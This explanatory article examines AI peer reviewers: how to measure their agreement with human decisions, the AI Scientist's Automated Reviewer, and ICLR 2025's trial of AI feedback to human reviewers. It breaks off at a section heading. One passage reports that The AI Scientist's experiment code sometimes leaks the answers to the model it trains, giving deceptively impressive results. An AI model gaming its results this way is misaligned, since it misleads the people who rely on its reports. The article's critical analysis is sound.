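# AI reviewers on trial: automated peer review, the ICLR 2025 feedback experiment and the Agents4Science 2025 conference

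## What an AI reviewer does and how its judgement is tested

In peer review, specialists read new research and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. The most prestigious venues in machine learning are conferences, and work on AI reviewers often refers to two of them, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Both depend on volunteer reviewers. ICLR received 11,603 submissions for 2025, 61% more than the year before. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) attribute a decline in the quality of reviews to this kind of growth.

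An AI reviewer is a language model, or several combined, that reads a paper and returns scores, comments or a recommendation to accept or reject it. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners built one into The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers and then grades them. The organisers of Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, had AI models review papers whose first authors were also AI models. ICLR 2025 used AI in a more limited way, giving human reviewers AI feedback on the reviews they had written. People often say of such trials that the AI did about as well as a human reviewer, which can mean several things, some much less impressive than others.

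### What a conference asks of its reviewers

The form in NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) is typical. The reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and asks the authors a few questions, ideally ones whose answers could change the verdict. The reviewer then rates the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Quality means technical soundness, or whether the evidence supports the claims, and significance means whether other people will use or build on the work. Finally, the reviewer gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 3 means the reviewer may not have checked the mathematics carefully.

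Reviewers advise on whether to accept a paper, but other people make the decision. At ICLR, about four reviewers read each paper. The authors reply, then the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide also encourages area chairs to meet reviewers online about borderline papers. According to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs, they keep standards consistent across area chairs and take the hardest cases to the program chairs, who run the selection.

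Much of this work is manuscript-only review, in which the reviewer judges the text and figures without the code, data or logs behind them. Both conferences let reviewers decide whether to read supplementary material. NeurIPS gives safety advice to reviewers who want to run submitted code but does not require them to run it, and its 2026 guidelines tell reviewers of theory papers that they need not verify every line of a proof. So a human reviewer can do everything the form requires and still miss an error in the code.

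### How a basic AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a program that extracts the text from a paper's PDF and prompts a language model to act as a reviewer for a prestigious conference. The prompt includes the conference's guidelines, its review form and the paper's text. The model returns the completed form, with scores, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a verdict. Plain text extraction drops the figures, and a model without a search tool has to judge originality from what it learned in training.

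A model gives somewhat different answers each time it runs on the same prompt, so builders usually combine several reviews. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the latest paper on The AI Scientist, generate five reviews with one model and then have the same model merge them in the role of area chair. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, instead took one review from each of three models from different companies and averaged the scores. Combining repeated runs of one model reduces its random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Using different models may help with that if they make different mistakes.

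### Agreement, leniency and real flaws

Agreement is how closely an AI reviewer's scores or decisions match those of human reviewers on the same papers. Leniency is a tendency to score papers higher than human experts do, or to accept papers that they reject. Neither measures whether the reviewer finds what is wrong with a paper, and an AI reviewer can agree closely with human reviewers without finding any flaws.

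Suppose a paper reports a new training method that beats an older one by two points. Its methods section discloses that the researchers tried twenty settings and kept whichever did best on the test data, so the gain may be luck. Three human reviewers overlook this and score the paper 5 out of 6. If an AI reviewer also overlooks it and gives a 5, it agrees perfectly with the humans despite missing the flaw. An AI reviewer that caught the problem and gave a 2 would be marked wrong in a test of agreement.

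*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, criticises most earlier evaluations for comparing overall scores and verdicts. A matching verdict does not show whether the individual criticisms are correct, important, or supported by evidence.

### The measures, worked on ten invented papers

The table below compares the scores of an invented AI reviewer with those of invented human reviewers on the NeurIPS scale of 1 to 6, where 4 or more means accept. An experimenter knows of five errors in these papers, and the last column shows which ones the AI reviewer pointed out.

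| Paper | Human score and decision | AI score and decision | Known errors | Errors the AI pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, accept | 6, accept | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5, accept | 5, accept | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4, accept | 5, accept | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4, accept | 3, reject | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3, reject | 4, accept | 0 | 0 |
| F | 3, reject | 4, accept | 1 | 0 |
| G | 3, reject | 3, reject | 0 | 0 |
| H | 2, reject | 4, accept | 1 | 0 |
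| I | 2, reject | 3, reject | 0 | 0 |
| J | 1, reject | 2, reject | 0 | 0 |

*Correlation*, usually Pearson's, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Here it is 0.79, which looks excellent. The *mean absolute difference* is the average gap between the two scores for each paper, ignoring which is higher. The gaps here add up to 9 over ten papers, so the mean is 0.9. Judging leniency also requires the direction of the gap. The AI reviewer averages 3.9 and the humans 3.2, so the AI reviewer is more lenient on average.

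The *false acceptance rate* is the share of papers rejected by humans that the AI reviewer accepts. Humans rejected six papers and the AI reviewer accepted three of those (E, F and H), so the rate is 0.50. The *false rejection rate* is the share of papers accepted by humans that the AI reviewer rejects, here one in four (paper D), or 0.25. Research papers usually call these the false positive and false negative rates. *Balanced accuracy* is one minus the average of the two:

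1 − (0.50 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625

A reviewer that flips a coin gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average, as does one that accepts every paper or rejects every paper. Plain accuracy is the share of matching decisions (0.60 here), so at a conference that rejects most papers, a reviewer that rejects everything gets a high score.

Correlation does not measure leniency. If every AI score were one point lower, the correlation would still be exactly 0.79, but the AI reviewer would now reject E, F and H, its false acceptance rate would drop to zero, and its balanced accuracy would rise to 0.875. A reviewer that is too generous can also have the same balanced accuracy as one that is too harsh. *Verify with Caution* (2025) documents this in a related field, software that checks whether sources support a text: on one dataset, two checkers had the same balanced accuracy with their two kinds of success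 rate swapped. Anyone choosing a reviewer therefore needs to know both its false acceptance rate and its false rejection rate.

Some papers also report an *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of papers the AI reviewer accepted that humans also accepted, here 3 of 6. Recall is the share of papers humans accepted that the AI reviewer also accepted, here 3 of 4. These give an F1 score of 0.60. Accepting all ten papers would have scored 0.57, so F1 is poor at detecting leniency.

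The *detection rate* is the share of known errors that a reviewer points out, here one of five, or 0.20. It should be reported with the number of *false alarms*, reports of errors that are not there, because a reviewer could raise its detection rate by complaining about everything. The AI reviewer caught its one error in paper D, which it rejected and the humans accepted, so its best piece of reviewing appears in the table as its only false rejection.

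### How far human reviewers agree with each other

No AI reviewer will match human decisions perfectly, so the natural comparison is how well humans match each other, which NeurIPS has measured twice. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of the conference's 1,678 submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9% (the paper's text prints 25.0%). The committees therefore agreed on about 74% of papers, compared with the 64% expected if each had accepted the conference's usual share at random. One committee accepted 43 papers in total, and the other accepted 22 of those.

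Cortes and Lawrence also tried to find out where the disagreement came from. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

y(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + ε(i, j)

Here f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous or severe one reviewer usually is, and ε is that reviewer's private opinion of the paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the model gave variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 for f, b and ε. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers do not share. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared half objective, which slightly overstates the case, since reviewers can also share a prejudice.

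The 2021 conference repeated the experiment on 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%, and that, as before, about half of the accepted list would change if the process were rerun. In some of the disagreements, one committee had found a flaw that the other had missed.

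This second experiment is the human baseline for most claims about AI reviewers. Yamada and colleagues left out the withdrawn papers, treated one committee's decisions as correct, and scored the other committee against them, as one would score an AI. The committees agreed on 99 acceptances and 462 rejections. The second committee rejected 107 papers that the first had accepted, a false rejection rate of 107/206, or 0.52. It accepted 96 that the first had rejected, a false acceptance rate of 96/558, or 0.17. Balanced accuracy is 0.654, which Yamada and colleagues report as 0.66.

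### Why matching the human baseline is a modest achievement

A balanced accuracy of 0.66 is closer to a coin flip (0.5) than to perfect agreement (1). The human committees' plain accuracy was 73%, the same as rejecting every paper would have scored. An AI reviewer that equals the human baseline therefore picks up some of what committees respond to, but that might be rigour, polish or fashionable topics.

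The target is also noisy. If half the papers a committee accepts would change on a rerun, even a perfect judge of research would often disagree with its decisions, and a mediocre one might not look much worse. Across 414 papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found essentially no correlation (0.05) between review scores and citations over the next seven years. Among rejected papers, lower scores went with fewer citations, and they concluded that the process was good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. They admit that citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result suggests that agreeing with humans about which accepted papers are best is weak evidence of good judgement.

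Comparing an AI reviewer's agreement with humans to humans' agreement with each other can easily be unfair by accident. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported that their AI reviewer's scores on 500 ICLR papers correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while two individual human reviewers correlated with each other at 0.14. They interpreted this as the AI agreeing with the average reviewer better than reviewers agree among themselves. But an average contains less noise than a single score, so almost any reviewer will correlate better with it. If every pair of humans correlates at 0.14, the correlation between one human and the average of three others is about 0.21, higher than the AI's.

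Consistency is a poor measure of correctness. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree closely and be wrong. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising and evaluating papers, measures how often pairs of AI models disagree and compares the results with the human figures of 23% and 25.9%. Many pairs drawn from different model families disagreed less often than the human committees did, though some did worse than a random baseline. Low disagreement could mean that the models are good judges, or that they are all misled by the same things.

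Cortes and Lawrence argue that human inconsistency is useful because, when committees make different mistakes, no one type of paper loses out every time, and a paper that one committee wrongly rejects has a fair chance with the next. If one AI reviewer read every submission to every conference, any kind of paper it misjudged would lose that chance.

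## Tests against past conference decisions: the reviewer inside The AI Scientist

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist could produce hundreds of papers in a week at about $15 each. Sakana AI built the system's AI reviewer, the Automated Reviewer, to grade them "without exhausting human reviewers". To check its grades, the developers also ran it on human-written papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected, and compared its decisions with the conference's.

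### How the Automated Reviewer reaches a verdict

The current version runs on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Like the basic AI reviewer described earlier, it works from the paper's extracted text, without the figures, and fills in a conference review form. It uses the 2022 NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, and the form includes scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10 and a decision to accept or reject.

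The model writes five such reviews from the same prompt, then merges them in the role of area chair. Its instructions for the merge are to be "critical and cautious", look for consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. The merging prompt that Yamada and colleagues print contains the five reviews and the guidelines but not the paper, so the model can't catch a flaw that all five reviews missed or check whether a criticism is true, as a human area chair could.

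Yamada and colleagues also tried a vision model that could read the figures, rounds of self-criticism, and sample human reviews in the prompt. Combining five reviews was the only change that improved every measure, so they kept it. They compared more than a dozen configurations on a small sample, with margins of error of about 0.1. The five-review version's balanced accuracy was 0.77 in that comparison and 0.69 in the main test, so some of its lead was probably luck.

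The Automated Reviewer doesn't search the literature or see the experiment logs that The AI Scientist keeps, and it can't take part in a rebuttal. Yamada and colleagues left the logs out because human reviewers usually judge only the finished paper and they wanted a fair comparison. That choice makes sense for measuring agreement with human judgments, but less sense for grading papers by a system that writes its own code and sometimes makes mistakes in it.

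### What the scores are for

The main purpose of the Automated Reviewer is to rank The AI Scientist's own papers. Yamada and colleagues had the system write papers with models ranging from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the average score rose with the model's release date. A fitted line explains about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). They also held the model fixed and varied the length of the experimental search from 4 to 32 steps, each a program that the system writes and runs. Papers based on more steps scored higher.

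The researchers infer from these trends that future versions will be substantially more capable, and Sakana AI calls the first trend a "clear scaling law". Both trends are based on the Automated Reviewer's scores, since no human panel scored these papers.

The samples are also small. Each model turned about three ideas into three or six papers. In the experiment on search steps, each setting produced six papers from three ideas, and the Automated Reviewer graded each paper five times. The error bars are calculated from all 30 grades as if they were independent. But the five grades of one paper differ mostly because of the reviewer's randomness, so the error bars understate how much the averages would change with new ideas.

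### The 2024 version

The first reviewer, described in *The AI Scientist*, ran on GPT-4o and cost 25 to 50 cents a review. Its builders tested it on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022 and reported a balanced accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.66 for the human committees at NeurIPS 2021. Its scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, compared with 0.14 between two individual humans. This second comparison favours the AI for the reasons given earlier.

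The balanced accuracy of 0.65 depended on how the builders defined an acceptance. When they used GPT-4o's own decisions, it accepted only 4% of the papers that humans had rejected, but it also rejected 76% of those that humans had accepted, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.60. When they instead counted any overall score of 6 or more as an acceptance, the false acceptance rate rose to 31%, the false rejection rate fell to 39%, and balanced accuracy rose to 0.65.

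Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that humans had rejected, which the builders attributed to a persistent "over-optimism bias". Even after they raised its acceptance cut-off to 8, it managed only 0.59. GPT-4o mini had the opposite problem and rejected 94% of the papers that humans had accepted. Neither model was much better than a coin flip at telling the two groups apart.

ICLR publishes its decisions, and the 2022 ones had been online for two years by then, so some of them could have been in GPT-4o's training data.

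### The 2026 results

The 2026 test addresses that problem. Yamada and colleagues ran the o4-mini reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions the model might have seen in training, and on a second set from 2025, after its training data ends. The table shows both results beside the 2024 reviewer and the human baseline. AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a reviewer scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

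| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, cut-off at 6 | ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Automated Reviewer (o4-mini) | ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Automated Reviewer (o4-mini) | ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

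Balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66 on the papers the model could not have seen. Yamada and colleagues accept that there may be some contamination but argue that its effect is minimal at most, since 0.66 still equals the human figure. That limited claim seems right. The margins of error are 0.04 and 0.03, so the drop could be due to chance, and memorised decisions clearly don't account for most of the agreement.

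Comparing the 2025 papers with those from earlier years can't rule out a different kind of leak, because it would affect both sets. For papers that ICLR accepted, the test used the final published version, which the authors had revised after reading their reviews. For rejected papers, it used the original submission. Yamada and colleagues list this as a possible slight bias. It probably makes the task easier, because the accepted papers have had an extra round of improvement. Final ICLR papers also normally carry their authors' names and a header marking them as published, and a plain text extraction would pass both to the model unless someone stripped them out.

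Yamada and colleagues also tested whether the automated reviewer and the human committee differ in accuracy, using equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. On the 2025 papers the reviewer scored 0.660 and the humans 0.663, which was not a significant difference. This does not show that they are equally accurate, because with 412 human decisions and 876 automated ones, a true gap of about five points in either direction would be compatible with the result.

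The Automated Reviewer appears to beat humans on F1 score, 0.67 to 0.49, and Sakana AI emphasizes this advantage in its announcement. But F1 rises with the share of accepted papers in the test set, which was about 44% in the 2025 set and 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. With the same error rates and the 2025 mix of papers, the human committee's F1 would be about 0.57. Accepting every paper in the 2025 set would give an F1 of 0.61, also higher than the humans' score. Yamada and colleagues say the difference between the two pools of papers could explain the reviewer's higher F1.

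The AUC comparison has a similar weakness. The human figure comes from yes-or-no decisions, for which the AUC equals the balanced accuracy (0.654, which rounds to 0.65). The Automated Reviewer's AUC is more informative. It means that, given one paper that ICLR accepted and one that it rejected, the reviewer ranks the accepted paper higher about two times in three.

### The same balanced accuracy with opposite errors

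On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer and the second human committee have the same balanced accuracy, but their error rates are almost exactly reversed. The Automated Reviewer accepts 52% of the papers that humans rejected and rejects 17% of those they accepted. The second human committee's rates are 17% and 52%.

To see how much this would matter at a conference, suppose 1,000 papers come in and a first human panel accepts 320 of them, the same 32% rate as at ICLR 2025. Those 320 count as the papers worth accepting. The Automated Reviewer and a second human panel then each judge all 1,000.

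| | Automated Reviewer | Second human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts from the 320 | 266 | 154 |
| Accepts from the other 680 | 354 | 116 |
| Total accepted | 620 | 270 |
| Share of the total that the first panel rejected | 57% | 43% |

The AI accepts nearly twice as many papers as the conference has room for, and humans rejected more than half of those papers. If it accepted papers at random, that share would be 68%, so its approval carries some information, but not much. The human panel's acceptances are better but far from error-free, as the NeurIPS experiments would suggest.

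The AI does better when it rejects. Of the 380 papers it rejects, only 54 (14%) are among the 320, compared with 166 (23%) of the 730 that the human panel rejects. A conference using this reviewer would therefore do better to treat its rejections as a warning than its acceptances as an endorsement, though it would still lose one in six of the papers worth accepting.

These figures are calculated from published error rates, and nobody has run such a conference. The human rates come from NeurIPS 2021 and the AI's from ICLR 2025, with different papers and a different share of accepted papers. Yamada and colleagues say no better comparison is available, because ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions and the NeurIPS experiment is the only modern one of its kind.

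The reviewer's leniency also depends on its instructions. In a smaller comparison, Yamada and colleagues told it to reject when uncertain. The false acceptance rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18, but the false rejection rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41, and balanced accuracy barely changed (0.72 to 0.73). With that instruction, the reviewer would accept about 310 of the 1,000 papers, close to the real number of places, and humans had rejected about 39% of those. That is slightly better than the second human panel, though the margins of error are about 0.1. An instruction to accept when uncertain raised the false acceptance rate to 0.88.

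Yamada and colleagues judged that neither instruction brought a meaningful improvement and kept the more lenient prompt. This is harmless for ranking papers, since the cut-off doesn't affect the order much. But the published false acceptance rate reflects one choice of prompt, so anyone who uses the reviewer to accept or reject papers should choose their own cut-off.

### An independent test that points the other way

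The figures so far come from the people who built the reviewer. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, installed the system and tested each part. To test the reviewer, they took ten human-written papers, five accepted and five rejected, from OpenReview, the website where ICLR and other conferences post submissions and decisions.

The system rejected nine of the ten papers. Beel and colleagues report that these included four of the five that humans had accepted, but also that humans had rejected the one paper the system accepted. These claims contradict each other, because a system that rejected only four of the five must have accepted the fifth. Balanced accuracy is 0.60 if humans had accepted that paper and 0.40 if they had rejected it, both close to the 0.50 expected from chance. Beel and colleagues saw a strong conservative bias, which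 seems to contradict the view that the reviewer's main fault is accepting too many papers.

The model is the likeliest explanation for these rejections. Beel and colleagues used the 2024 system with GPT-4o, which also rejected most accepted papers in the builders' own tests. Its own decisions rejected 76% of them in the 2024 paper. In the 2026 comparison of models, it rejected 88%, against 15% for o4-mini. At those GPT-4o rates, about four or five rejections out of five would be expected. At the 2026 reviewer's false rejection rate of 0.17, four or more out of five would occur less than once in 200 such tests. The test therefore confirms the builders' results for GPT-4o but provides little evidence about the newer reviewer.

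The test is also very small. If the system rejected four of the five accepted papers, its underlying false rejection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Beel and colleagues call the result indicative, and it can't support a much stronger claim.

Beel and colleagues' reading of the reviews may be more useful. They had The AI Scientist write seven papers on making recommender systems use less energy. Its reviewer rejected all seven, and the researchers agreed with the verdicts. Four of the papers contained incorrect or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or a leftover placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". One experiment was supposed to compare several settings, but the code used the same one throughout, which invalidated the result.

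The reviews mentioned none of the serious problems. They complained, with some reason, that the experiments used a single small dataset, but Beel and colleagues had supplied only that one. Other criticisms, such as weak theoretical justification, were valid but general. The reviewer had reached the right verdict without finding the main reasons for it, a gap that only tests with known errors can measure. Beel and colleagues thought the reviews were better than the lazy ones conferences sometimes receive, and plausible enough that an editor might not recognise them as AI-written. They recommended the tool for feedback, not as a replacement for reviewers.

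They also asked whether human decisions should be the benchmark, since an AI reviewer that disagrees with people might be detecting real weaknesses. That is possible, but a reviewer that rejects nine papers in ten will disagree with people whether or not it detects any.

### Three AI-written papers at an ICLR workshop

The builders of The AI Scientist also submitted its papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results in deep learning. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, with a lower bar for papers. This one accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

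Three of the 43 submissions were written by AI. The human reviewers knew that some were, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing any paper that might be AI-written. The organisers and ICLR's leadership had agreed to the experiment, and the team had decided beforehand to withdraw its papers whatever the outcome.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell short. Yamada and colleagues fairly describe this as a fully AI-generated paper passing standard peer review. But at a 70% acceptance rate, an average of about two in three ordinary submissions would be accepted, and there would be a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. On this tiny sample, the system did worse than the typical human author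 at the workshop.

People had also chosen which papers to submit. The system generated 25 ideas in core machine learning and 136 in applied areas. Yamada and colleagues picked three ideas, then one experiment and one write-up for each, from 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. They checked that each idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and matched the idea, and that the formatting was sound. They did not edit the papers. They argue that the same three papers would have existed without the filtering, at a higher total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to find them among the rest, and picking out good papers is the ability in question for AI reviewers.

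The successful paper tested whether penalising large changes between successive steps of a neural network's input representation would help the network combine learned rules in new ways, but the penalty didn't help. After the reviews, the team itself found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The paper also credited a 2016 textbook with a well-known type of network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had introduced in 1997. Its description of the penalty was so unclear that readers could think it applied to the network's hidden states, its internal memory.

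One of the human reviewers made that mistake, summarising the method as squeezing the hidden state. This reviewer praised the idea and gave the paper a 7. Another gave it a 6 with a confidence of 2 out of 5, which means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the work. Neither mentioned the overlap between training and test data, which was visible in the code but which a reviewer reading only the manuscript was unlikely to catch. The Automated Reviewer has to match the human verdict, which for this paper is rather shaky.

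### Can a reviewer tested on human papers rank AI-written ones?

The Automated Reviewer's main job is to grade papers written by AI, but the past ICLR decisions used to test it cover papers written by people. Sakana AI says the results suggest that it is as reliable as human reviewers for "newly written AI papers". Since this claim rests on the ICLR test, "AI papers" must mean papers about AI, though a quick reader could easily take it to mean papers written by AI.

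The builders have an argument for the wider claim. With its normal prompt, which sets the standard of a top conference, the Automated Reviewer rated all three workshop papers below the bar. The team's own researchers also concluded that none was good enough for the main conference. When Yamada and colleagues adjusted the prompt to workshop standards, the reviewer rated only one paper above the bar, the one that the human reviewers liked. This is the right sort of check, but with three papers, a reviewer that passed one at random would pick the right one a third of the time.

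They also cite their own informal inspection of a larger batch of papers from the 2024 system. They judged the papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best and those written with GPT-4o second, and the reviewer also scored Claude's papers highest. The people who inspected the papers had built both the writer and the reviewer.

Comparing the builders' two papers gives better support. In 2024 the GPT-4o reviewer gave an average of 3.82 to a batch of papers on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, that The AI Scientist had written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best paper scored 6. In the 2026 paper, a different reviewer scored what appears to be the same batch, with one paper fewer, and gave an average of 2.97 and a best score of 4. The averages for the other three writing models also dropped, by 0.7 to 1 point, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The lower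 scores remove much of the support for the claim in *The AI Scientist* that some of its papers exceeded the acceptance threshold of a top conference.

The newer reviewer also accepts about half of the human-written papers that ICLR rejected. It still gives AI-written papers 3 out of 10, which suggests that fluent text alone doesn't earn a high score. If a reviewer adds the same number of points to every paper, the ranking doesn't change.

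The extra points become a problem if they depend on which model wrote the paper. Newer models probably write clearer and more persuasive prose as well as running better experiments, and a reviewer that sees only the text has limited means of separating the two. Among human authors, a polished paper is some evidence of careful work, so rewarding polish may have helped the reviewer match ICLR's decisions. Polish is weaker evidence when the author is an AI, which can produce it with little effort. Part of the upward trend could therefore come from better writing, and the published figures are not enough to estimate how much.

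Some of The AI Scientist's errors would even raise its papers' review scores. A common failure in its language-modelling experiments is code that gives the model access to the words it is supposed to predict. Yamada and colleagues describe this as a subtle form of cheating that produces deceptively impressive results. These would look like strong findings in the manuscript, and a better programmer might unintentionally hide the leak more thoroughly.

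For a case study in the 2024 paper, the builders closely examined one of the system's diffusion papers. They found that a component meant to expand the input did almost nothing because of an error. The diffusion paper also reported a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better, although the result had worsened from 0.090 to 0.093. The reviewer gave the paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it. It sensibly asked for better theoretical justification and more varied datasets, but its list of weaknesses did not include the false improvement, which was there in the text. It also criticized an unclear "autoencoder aggregator", but the code that *The AI Scientist* prints for the method has no component of that name. The term may have come from the sample human review in the prompt. The builders concluded that the reviewer had only partly caught the paper's real shortcomings, and that finding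 them took some knowledge of the field.

This was the older GPT-4o reviewer, and newer models may well do better. People could test directly whether the rankings hold by blindly scoring a few dozen papers written with weak and strong models and comparing their order with the Automated Reviewer's. So far Yamada and colleagues have blind human scores for three papers, all from the same version of The AI Scientist.

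## The randomised trial at ICLR 2025: AI feedback to human reviewers

In ICLR's 2025 trial, an AI read reviews that people had written and sent each reviewer private comments on passages that were vague, mistaken about the paper or unprofessional. It gave no scores or verdicts on the papers, and reviewers were free to ignore its comments. The trial measured whether the comments changed what reviewers wrote, whereas the tests of the Automated Reviewer measured how well an AI reproduces human decisions.

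The trial was much larger and better designed than those tests. Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose half of nearly 45,000 reviews to be eligible for feedback, so any difference between the two halves that is too big to be chance must come from the feedback. But some of the trial's best-known figures do not compare those two halves.

### How the Review Feedback Agent works

The system, called the Review Feedback Agent, ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Thakkar and colleagues picked it after a blind comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent waited an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, to leave time for small corrections. It then read the paper's extracted text and the written parts of the review, without the reviewer's scores, and processed them in four steps:

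1. Two copies of the model, the *actors*, separately draft a list of comments from the review that need work, with a suggestion for each.
2. An *aggregator* merges the two lists and drops duplicates.
3. A *critic* checks the suggestions against the paper, corrects or deletes wrong ones, and removes any that are nitpicking or mere praise.
4. A *formatter* lays out the result as pairs, each with the reviewer's comment and the feedback on it.

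The actors use a checklist to look for requests for something the paper already contains, vague or unjustified claims, complaints about novelty that cite no similar work, and personal attacks. An actor can tell a reviewer that the paper already answers a question only if it quotes the passage exactly, and it must not comment if it is unsure. According to the prompt, most review comments are fine as they are and needless feedback would annoy people.

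A language model then runs four *reliability tests* on the finished feedback. It checks whether the feedback does more than praise the reviewer, addresses the reviewer and not the paper's authors, adds something to the original comment, and has the right format. If the feedback fails any of them, the whole process runs once more, and after a second failure the reviewer gets nothing. Thakkar and colleagues say the tests reduce the risk of hallucination, but none of them checks whether the feedback is true. Only the critic, which is the same model that wrote the drafts, checks that.

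The researchers refined the prompts on 50 weak reviews from ICLR 2024 until the feedback on all 50 was good and passed every test. Because they tuned the system on those same reviews, the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones. The live result is more informative, with over 96% of the feedback passing. Feedback on each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents, or roughly $11,000 for all the reviews in the feedback group.

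### Three comments and their revisions

One reviewer wrote that a paper's three theorems needed an assumption called interpolation, "which is considered a strong assumption to have". The paper was about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Interpolation means, roughly, that a single model can fit every device's data at once. The agent asked the reviewer to explain why the assumption was a problem in this paper, name cases where it might fail, and suggest how the authors could relax or justify it.

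The revised comment is several times longer and much better. The reviewer acknowledged that the paper explains when the assumption holds, cited two earlier papers that go beyond it, and pointed to an appendix in one of them that shows how a related algorithm behaves without the assumption. The reviewer then asked the authors what prevented them from extending their proof. The agent had only asked for reasons, and the reviewer supplied all of this knowledge.

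Another reviewer complained that an image classification method had not been tried on other visual tasks. The agent suggested asking how the method might be adapted to tasks such as object detection, and offered two example questions. The reviewer pasted both into the review and changed nothing else. The authors received a more specific request, but the AI had written the added questions.

In the third example, the agent corrected a reviewer's oversight. The reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, Meta's family of language models. The agent replied that the paper already appeared to report results for one Llama model, and asked whether that answered the question. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead.

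This last kind of feedback was rare, largely because the agent had to be certain of the error and quote the paper. Most of the feedback asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific. Nearly half of it asked them to clarify a concern about methods.

### Who received feedback

Before reviewing began in October 2024, Thakkar and colleagues randomly split the papers into three equal groups. No reviews were eligible for AI feedback in the first group, a random half of each paper's reviews were eligible in the second, and all reviews were eligible in the third. Across the 11,553 papers, this put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

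In the feedback group, 18,946 reviews (84%) received feedback. The agent found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the others, and the feedback on the remaining 829 failed the reliability tests. The preprint reports that less than 8% of the selected reviews went without feedback, but the correct figure is 16%. The preprint's percentage, like the 42.3% it gives for reviews that received feedback, is a share of all the reviews in the trial.

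A fair comparison has to include that 16%, because the control group also contains reviews that were good enough not to need feedback, and nobody knows which they are. Analysing everyone by the group they were assigned to, whatever happened afterwards, is called *intention to treat*. Thakkar and colleagues use it for only some results, as the last column of this table shows.

| Measure | Control | Feedback | Reviews or papers counted under "Feedback" |
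|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised | 9.4% | 26.6% | Only reviews that received feedback |
| Average words added before the rebuttal | 7 | 21 | Whole feedback group |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the rebuttal | 7.5% | 8.1% | Only reviews that received feedback |
| Average length of authors' rebuttals, in words | 807 | 855 | Whole feedback group |
| Average length of reviewers' replies, in words | 110 | 116 | Whole feedback group |
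| Reviewers who changed a score during the rebuttal | 30.6% | 31.7% | Only reviews that received feedback |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% | Papers with at least one review in the feedback group |

### How many reviewers revised

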